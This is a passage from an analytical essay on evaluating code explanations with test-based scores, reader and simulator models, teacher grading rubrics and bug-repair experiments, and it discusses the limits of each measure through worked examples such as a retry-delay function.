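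The tests may also have missed whatever the docstrings did add. A tool generated the tests, and on average they covered 58.7% of the branches (the alternative paths through a program), compared with 93.2% for a set of simpler classes written for a benchmark. If a docstring describes what happens on a path that no test runs, following it can't raise the score. In a sample of 78 test suites, nine contained no explicit check and only expected certain calls to raise an exception.

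Finally, the models passed only 25% to 34% of tests on the real classes whatever they were given, against 84% to 89% on the simpler ones. Many failures were attribute errors, which occur when code tries to use an attribute or method that an object doesn't have. A model without access to the rest of the project will make such mistakes even if the docstrings are excellent.

Long, generated documentation made a much larger difference than this in the repository test by Bae and colleagues, although programmers' own docstrings again added little.

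### Readers that correct or bypass the explanation

A reader model can also write the correct program from a wrong explanation, as when the name `second_distinct` supplies the word missing from Explanation B. Lift doesn't expose the error. If nine of ten programs pass with B, lift is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as for the accurate Explanation A.

The most detailed recent evidence of this sort of behaviour concerns text classifiers, not code. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that scores explanations of a classifier by how well they help someone predict its outputs. In the automated version, a language model, called a simulator, makes the predictions.

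The classifiers assigned texts to categories, such as a profession for a biography or positive and negative for a film review. In the fullest version of the task, the simulator received 20 texts with the classifier's labels and an explanation of how the classifier worked, then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The explanations were lists of concepts, lists of influential words or rationales in prose. As a control, the simulator got the same prompt without the explanation. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier had mislabelled half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score about 0.5.

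For three of the four simulators, concept explanations raised scores of around 65 out of 100 by only about one to three points. Prose rationales gave no reliable gain, and word lists helped only one simulator significantly. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. Its results may reflect weaker ability, because it also agreed less with the classifiers.

The film reviews show most clearly that the simulators were giving their own judgment of each review instead of predicting the classifier's mistakes. Even without examples or explanations, each simulator gave the correct sentiment for more than 90% of the reviews but matched the classifier only about half the time. Poché and colleagues also tried telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where the simulator disagreed, and this generally lowered the scores.

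The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another offered only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the label. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

One remedy is to hide the category names so that the simulator can't rely on them, as an earlier version of the method did with labels such as "Class_0". But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested this with a dummy explanation that said which category each label stood for and nothing about how the classifier made its decisions. It beat every real method and scored 0.138 above the control.

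Researchers who rename a function to `f` before asking a model to rebuild it could run into the same difficulty. An explanation that reads "This is a standard binary search" lets the model recall a textbook version. That explanation is accurate and very helpful if the function is standard, but wrong if the function departs from the textbook. Only a test of that difference will catch the error.

Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases where the classifier is wrong, adding a dummy explanation that leaks the labels, and choosing tasks that a model can't easily solve from what it already knows. The gains from explanations were clearest on a set of texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. They also recommend using several simulators, reporting the results and effect sizes for each one separately, and repeating the tests enough times to get stable results.

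They caution that their results don't prove that the simulators didn't use the explanations. A small gain could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information. All four simulators were fairly small models working without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones might behave differently. Code is also harder to guess than a category. A simulator choosing between three professions will often be right by luck, but a reader model has to get every tested detail of a function right, and the signature alone was rarely enough in Bae and colleagues' test. Bypassing the explanation is probably most serious for familiar functions with descriptive names, which are common in benchmarks such as HumanEval.

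### Do the same explanations help people and models?

Even if a simulator uses an explanation, a person might not benefit from it in the same way. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both simulators and people. They studied explanations of a language model's answers, not of source code, so their results are only indirect evidence about code explanations.

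The model being explained answered a yes/no question and gave its reasons. For example, it answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The evaluators then predicted its answer to an altered question, such as whether the Oscars would work if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. They predicted first without the explanation and then with it. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. Two model judges, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models.

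The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. The judges' accuracy seemed to improve far more, by about 30 points on average for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger.

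These gains aren't comparable, however. The judges could decline to make a prediction, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose yes or no. The judges declined less often when they had the explanation, which accounts for much of their improvement. When the stronger judge did predict GPT-4's answers, the explanation changed its accuracy by −1.7 to +5.2 points, depending on the type of question and explanation. That is much closer to the volunteers' two points, although the judge made predictions on different sets of questions with and without the explanation.

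Hong and Roth measured how often the model judge and the volunteers made the same yes/no prediction. They didn't measure whether people and models agreed on which individual explanations help. The predictions matched 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Those overall figures match the average for the weaker judge, while the stronger judge's average is about 57% in both conditions. This agreement is weak, since two evaluators flipping coins would agree half the time, and the explanations didn't increase it.

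The results for different types of question don't suggest much agreement between the volunteers and the model judges either. The volunteers improved most, by six points, on questions with background facts added by the researchers. The stronger judge improved least on these, by one or two points with GPT-4's explanations, because it already did well without explanations. But each of the volunteers' figures is based on 100 questions, so six points is only six answers. The study gives no good reason to treat a model's gain as an estimate of a person's, and it is too small to show how much the two differ.

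### Accurate explanations that fail

A weak reader model can fail to rebuild a function even from a good explanation. HumanEval's docstrings help show how often this happens, because people wrote them as complete problem statements. Allamanis and colleagues report that DeepSeekCoder-33B solved 75.6% of the problems from these docstrings and PaLM 2-S solved 19.5%. Most of PaLM 2-S's failures must therefore have been on problems that the docstring explained well enough for a stronger model. If PaLM 2-S fails to rebuild a function from a new explanation, that is very little evidence against the explanation.

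Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. Some of the tests that Yu and colleagues first generated checked details of one correct solution, such as the exact wording of an error message, and could have rejected other correct solutions. An explanation may accurately say that a function raises an error for an empty list but leave out the wording of the message. Code written from that explanation with a different message would fail such a test, although few people would call the explanation wrong.

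### How much can better controls fix?

Supporters of test-based scores can reply that these are faults in particular experiments and that researchers know how to reduce them. I think they are largely right about behavioural alignment.

Researchers can find gaps in the tests by running them on mutants, which are copies of the code with small deliberate errors. They can also check that correct alternative implementations pass. To check the reader, they can give it an explanation that people have confirmed is accurate. If it fails with that one, its failures with other explanations are weak evidence that those explanations are inaccurate. They can also give it an explanation with a deliberate error. If the pass rate doesn't fall, either the tests don't cover the error or the reader is correcting it.

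Changing the program is an even better check on guessing. Suppose a researcher edits `second_distinct` to return the third-largest distinct value, keeps the old name, and updates the tests. An accurate explanation of the edited function has to mention the third-largest value. A reader that relies on the name or on memory will return the second-largest and fail. For much the same reason, Poché and colleagues recommend adding cases that the classifier gets wrong, where prior knowledge and the system being explained give different answers.

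Testing several reader models shows whether a result is peculiar to one of them. A pass is good evidence that the explanation describes the tested behaviour correctly if, across several models, programs pass with the accurate explanation but fail both with the altered one and without any explanation.

Some errors would remain even then. Tests cover a limited number of inputs, and Allamanis and colleagues note that no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Several readers may also share assumptions. Three of the simulators in the classifier study made the same prediction about 85% of the time, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent readers.

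An explanation can also pass with a false statement in it if the reader doesn't need that statement. `pick` sorts its values, so the time it takes grows slightly faster than the number of distinct values. If an explanation claimed that the function ran in linear time, a reader could ignore the claim, sort the values and still pass every test.

Editing the function means it needs a new explanation, so the result shows how well the writer and reader models handle unexpected code in general. It can't show whether the explanation of the original function was accurate, or whether the reader model relied on it.

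## What does a passing score leave unmeasured?

Two explanations can get the same score even though one would help a developer much more. This can happen even when both explanations are completely accurate, the tests are thorough, and the reader model works only from the text.

### Seven differences that don't change the score

This Python function belongs to a program that sends requests to a server:

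```
def retry_delay(attempt):
    return min(2 ** attempt, 60)
```

When a request fails, the program waits this number of seconds before sending it again. Attempts start at 0, so the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, then 60 seconds for every later attempt. Suppose the tests cover attempts 0 to 10, and a basic explanation reads: "Returns how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed request: 1 for attempt 0, doubling with each attempt, up to 60."

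Each row of the table pairs two invented but accurate explanations. A competent reader model should be able to write a correct function from any one of them.

| Quality | One explanation | Another with the same expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Level of abstraction | "Raises 2 to the power of attempt and returns the result or 60, whichever is smaller." | The basic explanation |
| Purpose and design rationale | The basic explanation | The basic explanation, plus: "The wait doubles to give an overloaded server time to recover." |
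| Concision | "This function has one parameter, attempt. It uses attempt to work out a number, and it returns that number. The number is how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed request. It is 1 for attempt 0, it doubles with each attempt, and it never goes above 60." | The basic explanation |
| Order | "Never above 60. Doubles with each attempt. Is 1 for attempt 0. This is how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed request." | The basic explanation |
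| Vocabulary suited to the reader | "Capped exponential backoff in seconds, with base 2, a cap of 60 and attempts numbered from 0." | The basic explanation |
| Guidance on when to use the code | The basic explanation | The basic explanation, plus: "Retry only requests that are safe to send twice, such as searches but not payments." |
| Warnings about untested behaviour | The basic explanation | The basic explanation, plus: "An attempt of −1 gives half a second instead of an error." |

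A developer who reads that the function raises 2 to a power still has to work out that the result is a waiting time. A developer considering a fixed one-second wait instead needs to know why the wait doubles. The padded explanation is more than twice as long as the basic one and adds nothing, and the reordered one identifies the numbers only in the last sentence. Without the advice about payments, a developer might use the function to retry a payment and charge a customer twice. Without the warning, a developer might not realize that a counter starting at −1 by mistake gives a shorter wait and no error message.

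Vocabulary is different because neither version is better for everyone. Network programmers usually say "exponential backoff" for lengthening the wait after every failure. An experienced network programmer might prefer the short technical version, while a beginner would have to look up the term. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that what software users need from an explanation depends on their goals, prior knowledge and situation.

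Several of these qualities come from research on code comments. *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (2023) divides comment content into what the code does, why it is there, how to use it, how it works and what properties it has. It gives an example comment that covers all five. In their paper on *DocAgent*, a system for documenting repositories, Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025) describe helpful documentation as clear, concise text that gives the reasons behind the code, mentions edge cases and constraints, and guides developers on when and how to use it. They assess helpfulness separately from truthfulness.

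More tests would help with only one of the seven. If researchers added a test for attempt −1, the warning might affect the score, although a reader model that happened to write the same formula would pass without the warning. No test of this function can check the reason for the doubling or the advice about payments, because neither changes what the function returns.

### How much do order and wording matter to a model?

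An experiment on comments suggests that some of these differences have little effect on test results. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, took comments that three strong models had written at the top of their solutions to programming problems. They gave each set to four weaker models as the start of an answer to the same problem, let the models continue, and ran tests on the code.

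When the strong model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker models' pass rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The gain was still 11.7 points, 68% of the original, when the lines of the comments were in random order. Paraphrasing the comments, compressing them or making them sound less certain did no harm, but removing specific information about the task did. The gain disappeared when the researchers had a model replace the name of the algorithm or one key step with something wrong, keeping the length and tone the same.

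A score that behaves like this measures the correctness of the content well but its presentation poorly. Most people would find ten lines of comments in random order hard to follow, although Pan and colleagues didn't test people. The weaker models also had the original problem statement, which probably helped them make sense of the shuffled lines. Shuffling might hurt a model more if it had only the explanation. Order did matter somewhat, since shuffling removed about a third of the gain, mostly on easy problems.

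The content that helps a model may also differ from what a developer wants. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly different kinds of comment influenced two models repairing Java methods. Comments on how the method worked had the most influence on both models, and these were the closest to the step-by-step descriptions to which programming teachers give lower marks. Comments on usage and properties had the least influence on one model, and comments on what the method did had the least on the other. These are estimates of influence inside two particular models, so they don't show which comments would raise a test-based score.

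### What do teachers look for in an explanation?

Teachers have long set "explain in plain English" questions, in which students read a short piece of code and describe its purpose. These questions provide the best direct comparison between test-based scores and human judgement, because researchers have graded the same explanations both ways.

Teachers commonly distinguish two kinds of correct answer. A relational answer says what the code achieves as a whole, such as "counts the even numbers in the list". A multistructural answer describes the steps without saying what they achieve together, such as "set a counter to zero, go through the list, add one if the remainder is zero, return the counter". The terms come from the SOLO taxonomy, a general classification of learning outcomes. Teachers prefer relational answers because a student can translate code into English line by line without understanding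 it.

That reason applies to students more than to developers. A teacher uses the explanation to judge what its writer understood, but a developer uses it to understand the code, so a line-by-line answer with a low mark may still be useful to a developer. The low mark does show that informed readers see a large difference between explanations that get equal test scores.

Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020), in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, tried to grade answers on a four-level scale based on SOLO and found it unreliable because answers differed in correctness, level of abstraction and ambiguity all at once. They considered marking each separately, but decided that this would take too long and that many combinations weren't worth distinguishing. For example, if an answer is mostly wrong, it hardly matters whether it is ambiguous. They settled on a single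 scale from 0 to 6 that takes all three into account.

One of their examples is code that subtracts y from every element of x. The answer "Decreases every value in x by y" scores 6. Saying that the code "decreases scale of vector x by y" scores 3, because changing the scale usually means multiplying or dividing, so the marker can't tell whether the student understood. Saying that the code sets every element to −y scores 2, because it is right that the same thing happens to every element but wrong about the operation.

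Another question uses a function that finds the position of the smallest number in an array. One student described which variables the function declares, what the loop compares and when each variable changes, but never mentioned the smallest number. Chen and colleagues give this answer as an example of a score of 1. A reader model could probably rebuild a working function from it, and the answer would then get full marks on a test-based score.

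The student lost marks for leaving out the purpose, not for including detail. An answer can include lower-level description and still score 6 if it is entirely correct and also states the key ideas clearly at a high level. The scale therefore barely measures concision.

Human grading also has weaknesses. Trained annotators graded 10,024 answers to 52 questions, with two people independently grading each answer first. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), had a median of 0.775, just below the usual standard of 0.8. On one question, agreement was worse than chance. One annotator gave 3 to answers that didn't mention that the code printed each number on its own line, while the other gave them 6. Tests would have applied the same standard to every answer. The single scale also hides some of the distinctions that motivated it, because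 an answer can get 1 either for being very low-level or for containing several errors.

### Code Generation Based Grading

Marking by hand is slow, so Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, automated it with a test-based explanation score. The method has three steps:

1. The system inserts the student's answer into a prompt that asks GPT-4 for a function that does what the answer describes. GPT-4 doesn't see the original code. The prompt tells it to write like a beginner, so that students can read the resulting code as feedback.
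2. The system runs the new function on tests that the teacher wrote for the question.
3. The student gets 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.

Smith and Zilles tried this on 6,380 exam answers to 42 questions from an introductory Python course. Teaching assistants, usually at least two per answer, had already marked the answers right or wrong. To be marked right, an answer had to be correct, unambiguous and high-level.

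The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.58 when GPT-4 wrote one function with its randomness turned off. When GPT-4 wrote five functions with more variety, kappa was 0.58 if a majority had to pass and 0.57 if only one had to. All three values conventionally count as moderate agreement. Generating more functions made almost no difference, so random variation in GPT-4's code was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

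Most disagreements were over answers that passed the tests but that the assistants had marked wrong. This happened especially often with very short code. For a function that returned `sum(lst)/len(lst)`, the assistants wanted students to say that it finds the average. An answer that described dividing the sum by the length passed the tests, because it is correct, but the assistants rejected it as too low-level. Functions that returned an absolute value, the larger of two numbers or the range of a list caused the same problem. (Smith and Zilles also give an example with a function that tests for even numbers, but the two answers they print describe odd numbers and should have failed.)

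The difference between "the average" and "the sum divided by the length" matters little to a developer, but in longer functions a line-by-line account leaves the reader with much more to work out. Agreement was better on some of the longer functions, with kappa above 0.8 both for one that added up the positive numbers in a list and for one that checked whether a list contained a value. This doesn't mean that the tests could tell high-level answers from low-level ones. Smith and Zilles suggest that such code was too complex to describe briefly line by line, and that students recognised patterns the course had taught them. If so, there were fewer low-level answers to disagree about.

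That explanation gives little reassurance about explanations written by language models. A model can easily list the steps of a long function, and Dristi and Dwyer found that Gemini often did. The students had also practised with the marking rules in homework and quizzes, which Smith and Zilles call the main limitation of their study. Agreement could easily be lower for writers who have never learned to give a high-level answer.

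The tests occasionally failed answers that the assistants accepted. One function returned the part of a string between two values, y and z, that the caller supplied. A student could correctly describe it as returning the text between y and z. The assistants could see from the code what y and z were, but GPT-4 had only the answer, so it wrote a function that looked for the letters "y" and "z", and the answer failed. A developer reading a comment next to the code would understand it as the assistants did.

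Ambiguity therefore affects the score only when the model picks the wrong interpretation, and even a clear answer can fail if the model lacks the context. Of the three qualities in Chen and colleagues' rubric, the tests measure correctness fairly well, ambiguity unreliably and level of abstraction hardly at all.

### Can the level of abstraction be recovered?

One solution is to keep the tests and add a separate measure of abstraction. In *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) count how many parts of the code an answer describes separately. They give GPT-4o the code and the student's answer and ask it to match each portion of the answer to the lines it describes. "Adds up the positive numbers" should match the whole function, giving one segment. An answer that describes setting x to zero, starting the loop, checking each value, adding it to x and returning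 x should give one segment per step. The prompt includes a worked example of each kind. The system classifies an answer as multistructural if its number of segments is above a chosen threshold.

The answers came from eight exercises in a first-year engineering course with 841 participating students. Two researchers labelled 200 answers to each exercise. Both labelled the answers to two of the exercises to check their agreement (kappas of 0.80 and 0.83), and they divided the other six exercises between them.

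With a threshold of one segment, the system agreed with the human labels only 68% of the time, and kappa was 0.30. GPT-4o often treated the student's description of the function's first line as a separate segment, so good high-level answers had two segments. When the researchers removed these extra segments, agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.61. Raising the threshold to two gave the same result without removing any segments. Agreement was still well below that between the two researchers, and the numbers of segments for the two kinds of answer overlapped considerably.

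Counting segments can also penalise useful detail. In one of the researchers' examples, a function returns the position of the first zero in an array, or −1 if there isn't one. A complete answer mentions both results, so it may have two segments even after the system removes the one for the function's first line. With a threshold of one, the system would classify that answer as multistructural, while one that left out the −1 would count as relational, even though a developer who calls the function needs to know about it. Smith and colleagues suggest removing or otherwise allowing for such segments, so someone has to decide for each question which details are acceptable.

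The same researchers tried another approach in *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025). They asked students to suggest a name for a function, in at most ten words, instead of describing it. Each of 366 students received one of four functions in a final exam. GPT-4o wrote a function from each name, and tests checked it as before.

Line-by-line answers almost disappeared, since a name has little room for them, but some vague names passed. One function counted the strings of a given length, and `count_strings` passed even though it leaves out the length. GPT-4o was also given the function's parameters and the teacher's assumptions about them, which were enough for it to guess the rest. Requiring five generated functions to pass every test eliminated `count_strings` but not `count_same_length`, which leaves out what is counted and what the length should match. The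 restriction made answers more abstract, but it made the tests worse at showing whether the student had understood the code.

Even a perfect classifier of abstraction would measure only one of the seven qualities. "Purpose" in these exam questions usually means what the code computes as a whole, such as an average, not why the program needs an average or why the programmer chose that method. An answer about `retry_delay` could be fully relational without mentioning overloaded servers or payments. A function name has even less room for reasons and warnings.

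### When is a narrow score enough?

Supporters of test-based scores can reply that no single score has to cover everything. If researchers claim only that an explanation agrees with the code's tested behaviour, it is unfair to criticise the score for ignoring concision or design rationale. Smith and Zilles take a similar view of their grading method. They say that its leniency may not bother teachers who accept correct but low-level answers, and that stricter teachers can add other checks.

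This reply works when someone only needs to know whether an explanation is accurate. A team could use the score to reject inaccurate explanations and then have people choose among the rest. A company could use it to check whether old comments still match code that has since changed. In both cases, a pass only has to mean that the explanation is probably correct, so it doesn't matter if correct explanations get the same score.

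The reply is even stronger when the intended reader is a language model. Smith and Zilles argue that their exercise is good practice because students will often have to describe programs to models that write code. If a course teaches that skill, getting a working program from the model is close to the outcome that matters, so a line-by-line description that produces one is a success even if a teacher would find it tedious.

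But the score must at least measure the accuracy of the text itself. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, show how a different kind of measure can fail to do this. They trained small language models to read code, write an explanation and then give structured facts about the code, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. During training, they used a simple classifier to predict these facts from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at the words of the explanation, and adjusted the model to make the facts easier for the classifier to predict.

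Coupling, the classifier's average accuracy on twelve such facts, reached 0.986, compared with 0.286 without the special training. But a manual review of 20 explanations found none that correctly described what the code did. One was for selection sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly moving the smallest remaining item into place. The model's structured facts about the code were correct, but its explanation was that the code "computes the sum of a list with a single pass".

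The measure might not reflect the explanation's text, because the classifier used the model's activations. The model had already processed the code when it produced the explanation, so its activations could carry information about the code that was missing from the text, which is all a developer would have.

Coupling is a classifier's accuracy, calculated without a test suite. A test-based score would probably have caught the error, because a reader model told to sum a list would write a function that fails every sorting test. The result is therefore not evidence that wrong explanations pass tests. It shows that researchers can learn very little about an explanation from a number close to 1 if they calculate it from something other than the text.

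The experiment also has two limitations. First, a fault in converting the model's output to text garbled the original explanations. When Ananthula and Kumarappan fixed this and repeated the experiment, the explanations were fluent but still described the wrong algorithms. Second, they had deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code, so it is unsurprising that the models wrote similar ones. Even so, coupling stayed near its maximum and did not reveal the mismatch.

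The defence of a narrow score fails when people use the score to choose the best of several accurate explanations. If they all pass, it gives no reason to prefer the one with a useful warning or the one that is easiest to read. It can even favour a less useful explanation. "Makes the program wait longer after each failed request, up to a minute" accurately describes `retry_delay` and may be all a developer needs when skimming an unfamiliar file. But it omits the length of the first wait and the fact that the wait doubles, so a reader model would have to guess both and would probably fail the tests, while the sentence about raising 2 to a power would pass.

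## Does an explanation that helps a model repair a program count as useful?

Developers often have to fix a broken function but rarely have to rebuild one from a description, so some researchers score explanations by how much they help with repair. They ask a model to fix a faulty program with and without the explanation, then run tests on the results. The difference in pass rates shows how much the explanation helped. This is close to measuring usefulness to developers, except that a model makes the repair instead of a developer.

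*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) trained a Qwen model to repair faulty mathematical proofs and explain the errors. The proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Another model, DeepSeek, then repaired 4% of proofs with explanations from the original Qwen and 29% with explanations from the trained one. DeepSeek did the repairs both times, so its own skill can't account for the difference. But the score doesn't show why the trained model's explanations worked better. They may have diagnosed the error well or simply contained the corrected step.

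### Failure explanations and repair rates

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, studied explanations of why a test fails. They took 12 real Java bugs, each confined to one function, and translated them into Python by hand so that models would be less likely to remember the published fixes. Without explanations, the models fixed 72–78% of the Java versions but only 31–50% of the Python ones. (The researchers judged the Java fixes by reading them and the Python fixes by running a test, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable.)

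The study varied the context a model saw before it wrote an explanation. The eight pieces of context were the code, the error message, the failing test, the docstring, and four extracts of the code lines most closely connected to the failure. The researchers tried each piece alone, every pair, every set of three, and all eight together, for a total of 93 combinations. They ran three models (gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) on every combination three times each.

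Each explanation got one point for each of six criteria it met. A formula based on sentence and word length decided readability, and an explanation counted as grounded in the code if it referred to at least two lines or functions. A model judge decided the other four:

- problem identification, which is whether the explanation names the right fault
- causal clarity, which is whether it traces a coherent chain from the fault to the failure
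- actionability, which is whether it gives a developer concrete next steps
- brevity

To check the judges, 12 people with a software background rated 24 of the explanations on these four criteria.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models (average) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Causal clarity | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Actionability | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
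| Brevity | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

The agreement figures don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that model judges can reliably replace people on every criterion except brevity. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time on the four criteria, slightly more often than the average model on each. Grok did pass every explanation on actionability, and it had the highest agreement of the three models. The sample contained too few bad explanations to show whether the judges could recognise one.

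Context clearly affected the scores. For DeepSeek, including the code in a pair of context pieces raised the average score by about 1.2 points out of 6, and including the failing test raised it by about 1.0. Including the docstring lowered it. The paper also warns that very large contexts make explanations vague, but the evidence is mixed, because DeepSeek and Grok both scored higher with all eight pieces than with any single one.

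In the repair comparison, the same model wrote the explanation, judged it, and wrote the fix. Porbeck and colleagues sorted the attempts by explanation score and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. The table shows the share of fixes that passed in each, with the lowest quarter before the arrow and the highest after it.

| Model | No explanation | One piece of context | Two pieces | Three pieces |
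|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 30.6% | 29.6% → 43.2% | 33.7% → 51.7% | 35.2% → 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 42.0% → 54.3% | 36.0% → 78.9% | 34.1% → 89.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 41.7% | 38.3% → 49.4% | 43.3% → 62.8% | 37.6% → 71.0% |

Fixes based on high-scoring explanations passed more often in every case. The gap was statistically significant with two or three pieces of context, but not with one. Problem identification, causal clarity and actionability were most strongly connected with repair, while readability and brevity were less so.

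DeepSeek did worse with poor explanations than with none in all three columns. Results for the other two models were mixed. Porbeck and colleagues tested only the gap between the quarters, not the gap between the lowest quarter and no explanation, and each no-explanation figure comes from just 36 attempts. Even for DeepSeek's largest shortfall (34.1% against 50.0%), a rough calculation gives about a 6% probability of a gap that size if the explanations made no difference. The true probability is probably higher, because the calculation treats the 36 attempts as independent although they cover only 12 bugs. Bad explanations may mislead a model, but this experiment is only weak evidence that they do.

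Differences in bug difficulty could also explain the gap between the quarters. Suppose six of the bugs are easy, so that a model both explains and fixes them well, and six are hard, so that it does neither. The highest quarter would then consist mostly of easy bugs and have a high repair rate, even if the explanations had no effect on repair. DeepSeek's results with two pieces of context fit this account well, because its overall pass rate was 50.0% both with and without explanations. The evidence that explanations help is stronger for gpt-5-mini, whose overall rate rose from 30.6% to 47.2% with two pieces and 51.2% with three. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would separate the effect of explanation quality from that of bug difficulty.

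Finally, the researchers counted a fix as passing if it made the triggering test succeed, and they ran no other tests. Imagine that `pick` has lost the line that removes duplicates, so it returns 9 for [9, 9, 5] when the test expects 5. A model that follows the incorrect explanation "The function should return the lowest score" will write `min(scores)`, which returns 5 and passes. On [9, 5, 3], the same code returns 3 instead of 5. Porbeck and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also compared the passing fixes with a minimal reference fix for each bug and found no clear evidence that better explanations made an exact match more likely.

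### Repairing a reinforcement-learning agent

A single pass or fail gives little information about how good a repair is. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded score for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Methods that try to explain an agent's behaviour include marking the inputs that influenced a decision and converting the behaviour into a readable decision tree.

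The proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, would compare these methods on agents with known faults. In one setting the agent moves around a six-by-six grid where a large treasure is worth 10 points, a small one 1, and a pit −5. One of the faults cuts large rewards down during training, so the agent never learns that large treasures are better. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, receives the faulty agent and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, for instance to check a guess about the fault, before it submits a repair. The repaired agent then performs its task in a separate environment that the coding agent can't alter, and its performance *P* gives the score:

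$$\text{repair score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

If the broken agent earns 20 points, the version without the fault earns 80 and the repaired one earns 50, the score is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5. The repair has recovered half of the points lost to the fault.

A skilled coding agent might have recovered much of that without help. Rachum and colleagues therefore subtract the score the agent gets on the same fault without an explanation method. If the agent reaches 38 points alone, its score is 0.3, and the method gets credit for the remaining 0.2.

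Clipping turns every negative score into 0, which can hide harm. Suppose the coding agent leaves performance at 20 when it works alone, but a misleading explanation leads it to make changes that reduce performance to 5. The unclipped scores are 0 and −0.25. Clipping makes both 0, so the explanation method looks useless rather than harmful. Rachum and colleagues plan to report the unclipped score too, and to use it to look for harmful methods. Clipping at 1 similarly hides repairs that make an agent better than the original.

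EvalXRL presents a design and three hypotheses but has no findings yet. The first hypothesis is that different methods will help with different faults, so no single ranking will be enough. The second is that a coding agent will sometimes fail to make a full repair even when it receives a plain description of the fault, because it can know what is wrong without being able to fix it. The third is that at least one method will do worse than no method on at least one fault, probably by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

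The design avoids some weaknesses of the failure-explanation study. The faults are known in advance, the coding agent doesn't grade its own explanations, and the score depends on performance across a whole task. However, each method comes with documentation, examples and tools, and improving these could raise its score without any change to the explanations. Rachum and colleagues accept that a score would measure the method and these materials together.

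### Running the explanation itself

Repair scores test the fix, so a false explanation can get credit for a fix that the model found by itself. Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, make part of the explanation executable. Their system reads a bug report, explores the code and produces three kinds of condition. For the version of `pick` that has lost its duplicate-removing line, they could be:

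- Input condition: the highest score occurs more than once, and the list also contains a lower score.
- Infection condition (what goes wrong inside the program): after sorting, the last two items are equal.
- Output condition: the function returns the highest score.

The system turns the input and output conditions into a property-based test, which generates many inputs that fit a description and checks the same property for each. If some inputs don't trigger the bug, or fail for an unrelated reason, the system revises the test. The finished explanation is therefore a claim about a whole class of inputs, and anyone can run it.

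AutoCodeSherpa produced a property-based test for 433 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and both conditions were correct in 318 of these (73.4%). Developers could also use the tests to check proposed patches. The tests rejected 105 of 245 incorrect patches from another coding system, while the best alternative rejected 47. The tests also wrongly rejected 19 of 151 correct patches.

In 53 of the misses, the test checked only whether the program raised an exception, so any patch that removed the exception passed. The conditions for `pick` have the same weakness. If a test checks only that the result isn't the highest score, `min(scores)` passes whenever the list contains a lower one. It would fail a test that requires the highest score below the maximum on [9, 9, 5, 3], because it returns 3 instead of 5.

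Kang and colleagues also ran a repair experiment, in which a language model turned the conditions into a prose report, which they gave to Agentless, a simple coding system. The share of its patches that passed the developers' test for the bug rose from 29.2% to 47.0%. They call these patches "plausible" because a patch can pass the test and still be wrong.

Much of this large gain might have come from the bug's location rather than the explanation of its cause. AutoCodeSherpa had already searched the project and run the code, so its report could also reveal where the bug was. With the report, Agentless's first guess at the faulty class or method was right 42.6% of the time, up from 27.3%. The experiment didn't test a report that gave only the location, so it doesn't show that explaining the cause helped.

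The property-based test can verify that the described inputs fail before a patch and whether they still fail after it. A model writes the prose in a separate step that no test checks, so a developer who reads only the report has to trust that the prose matches the test.

### Finding contradictions in the prose

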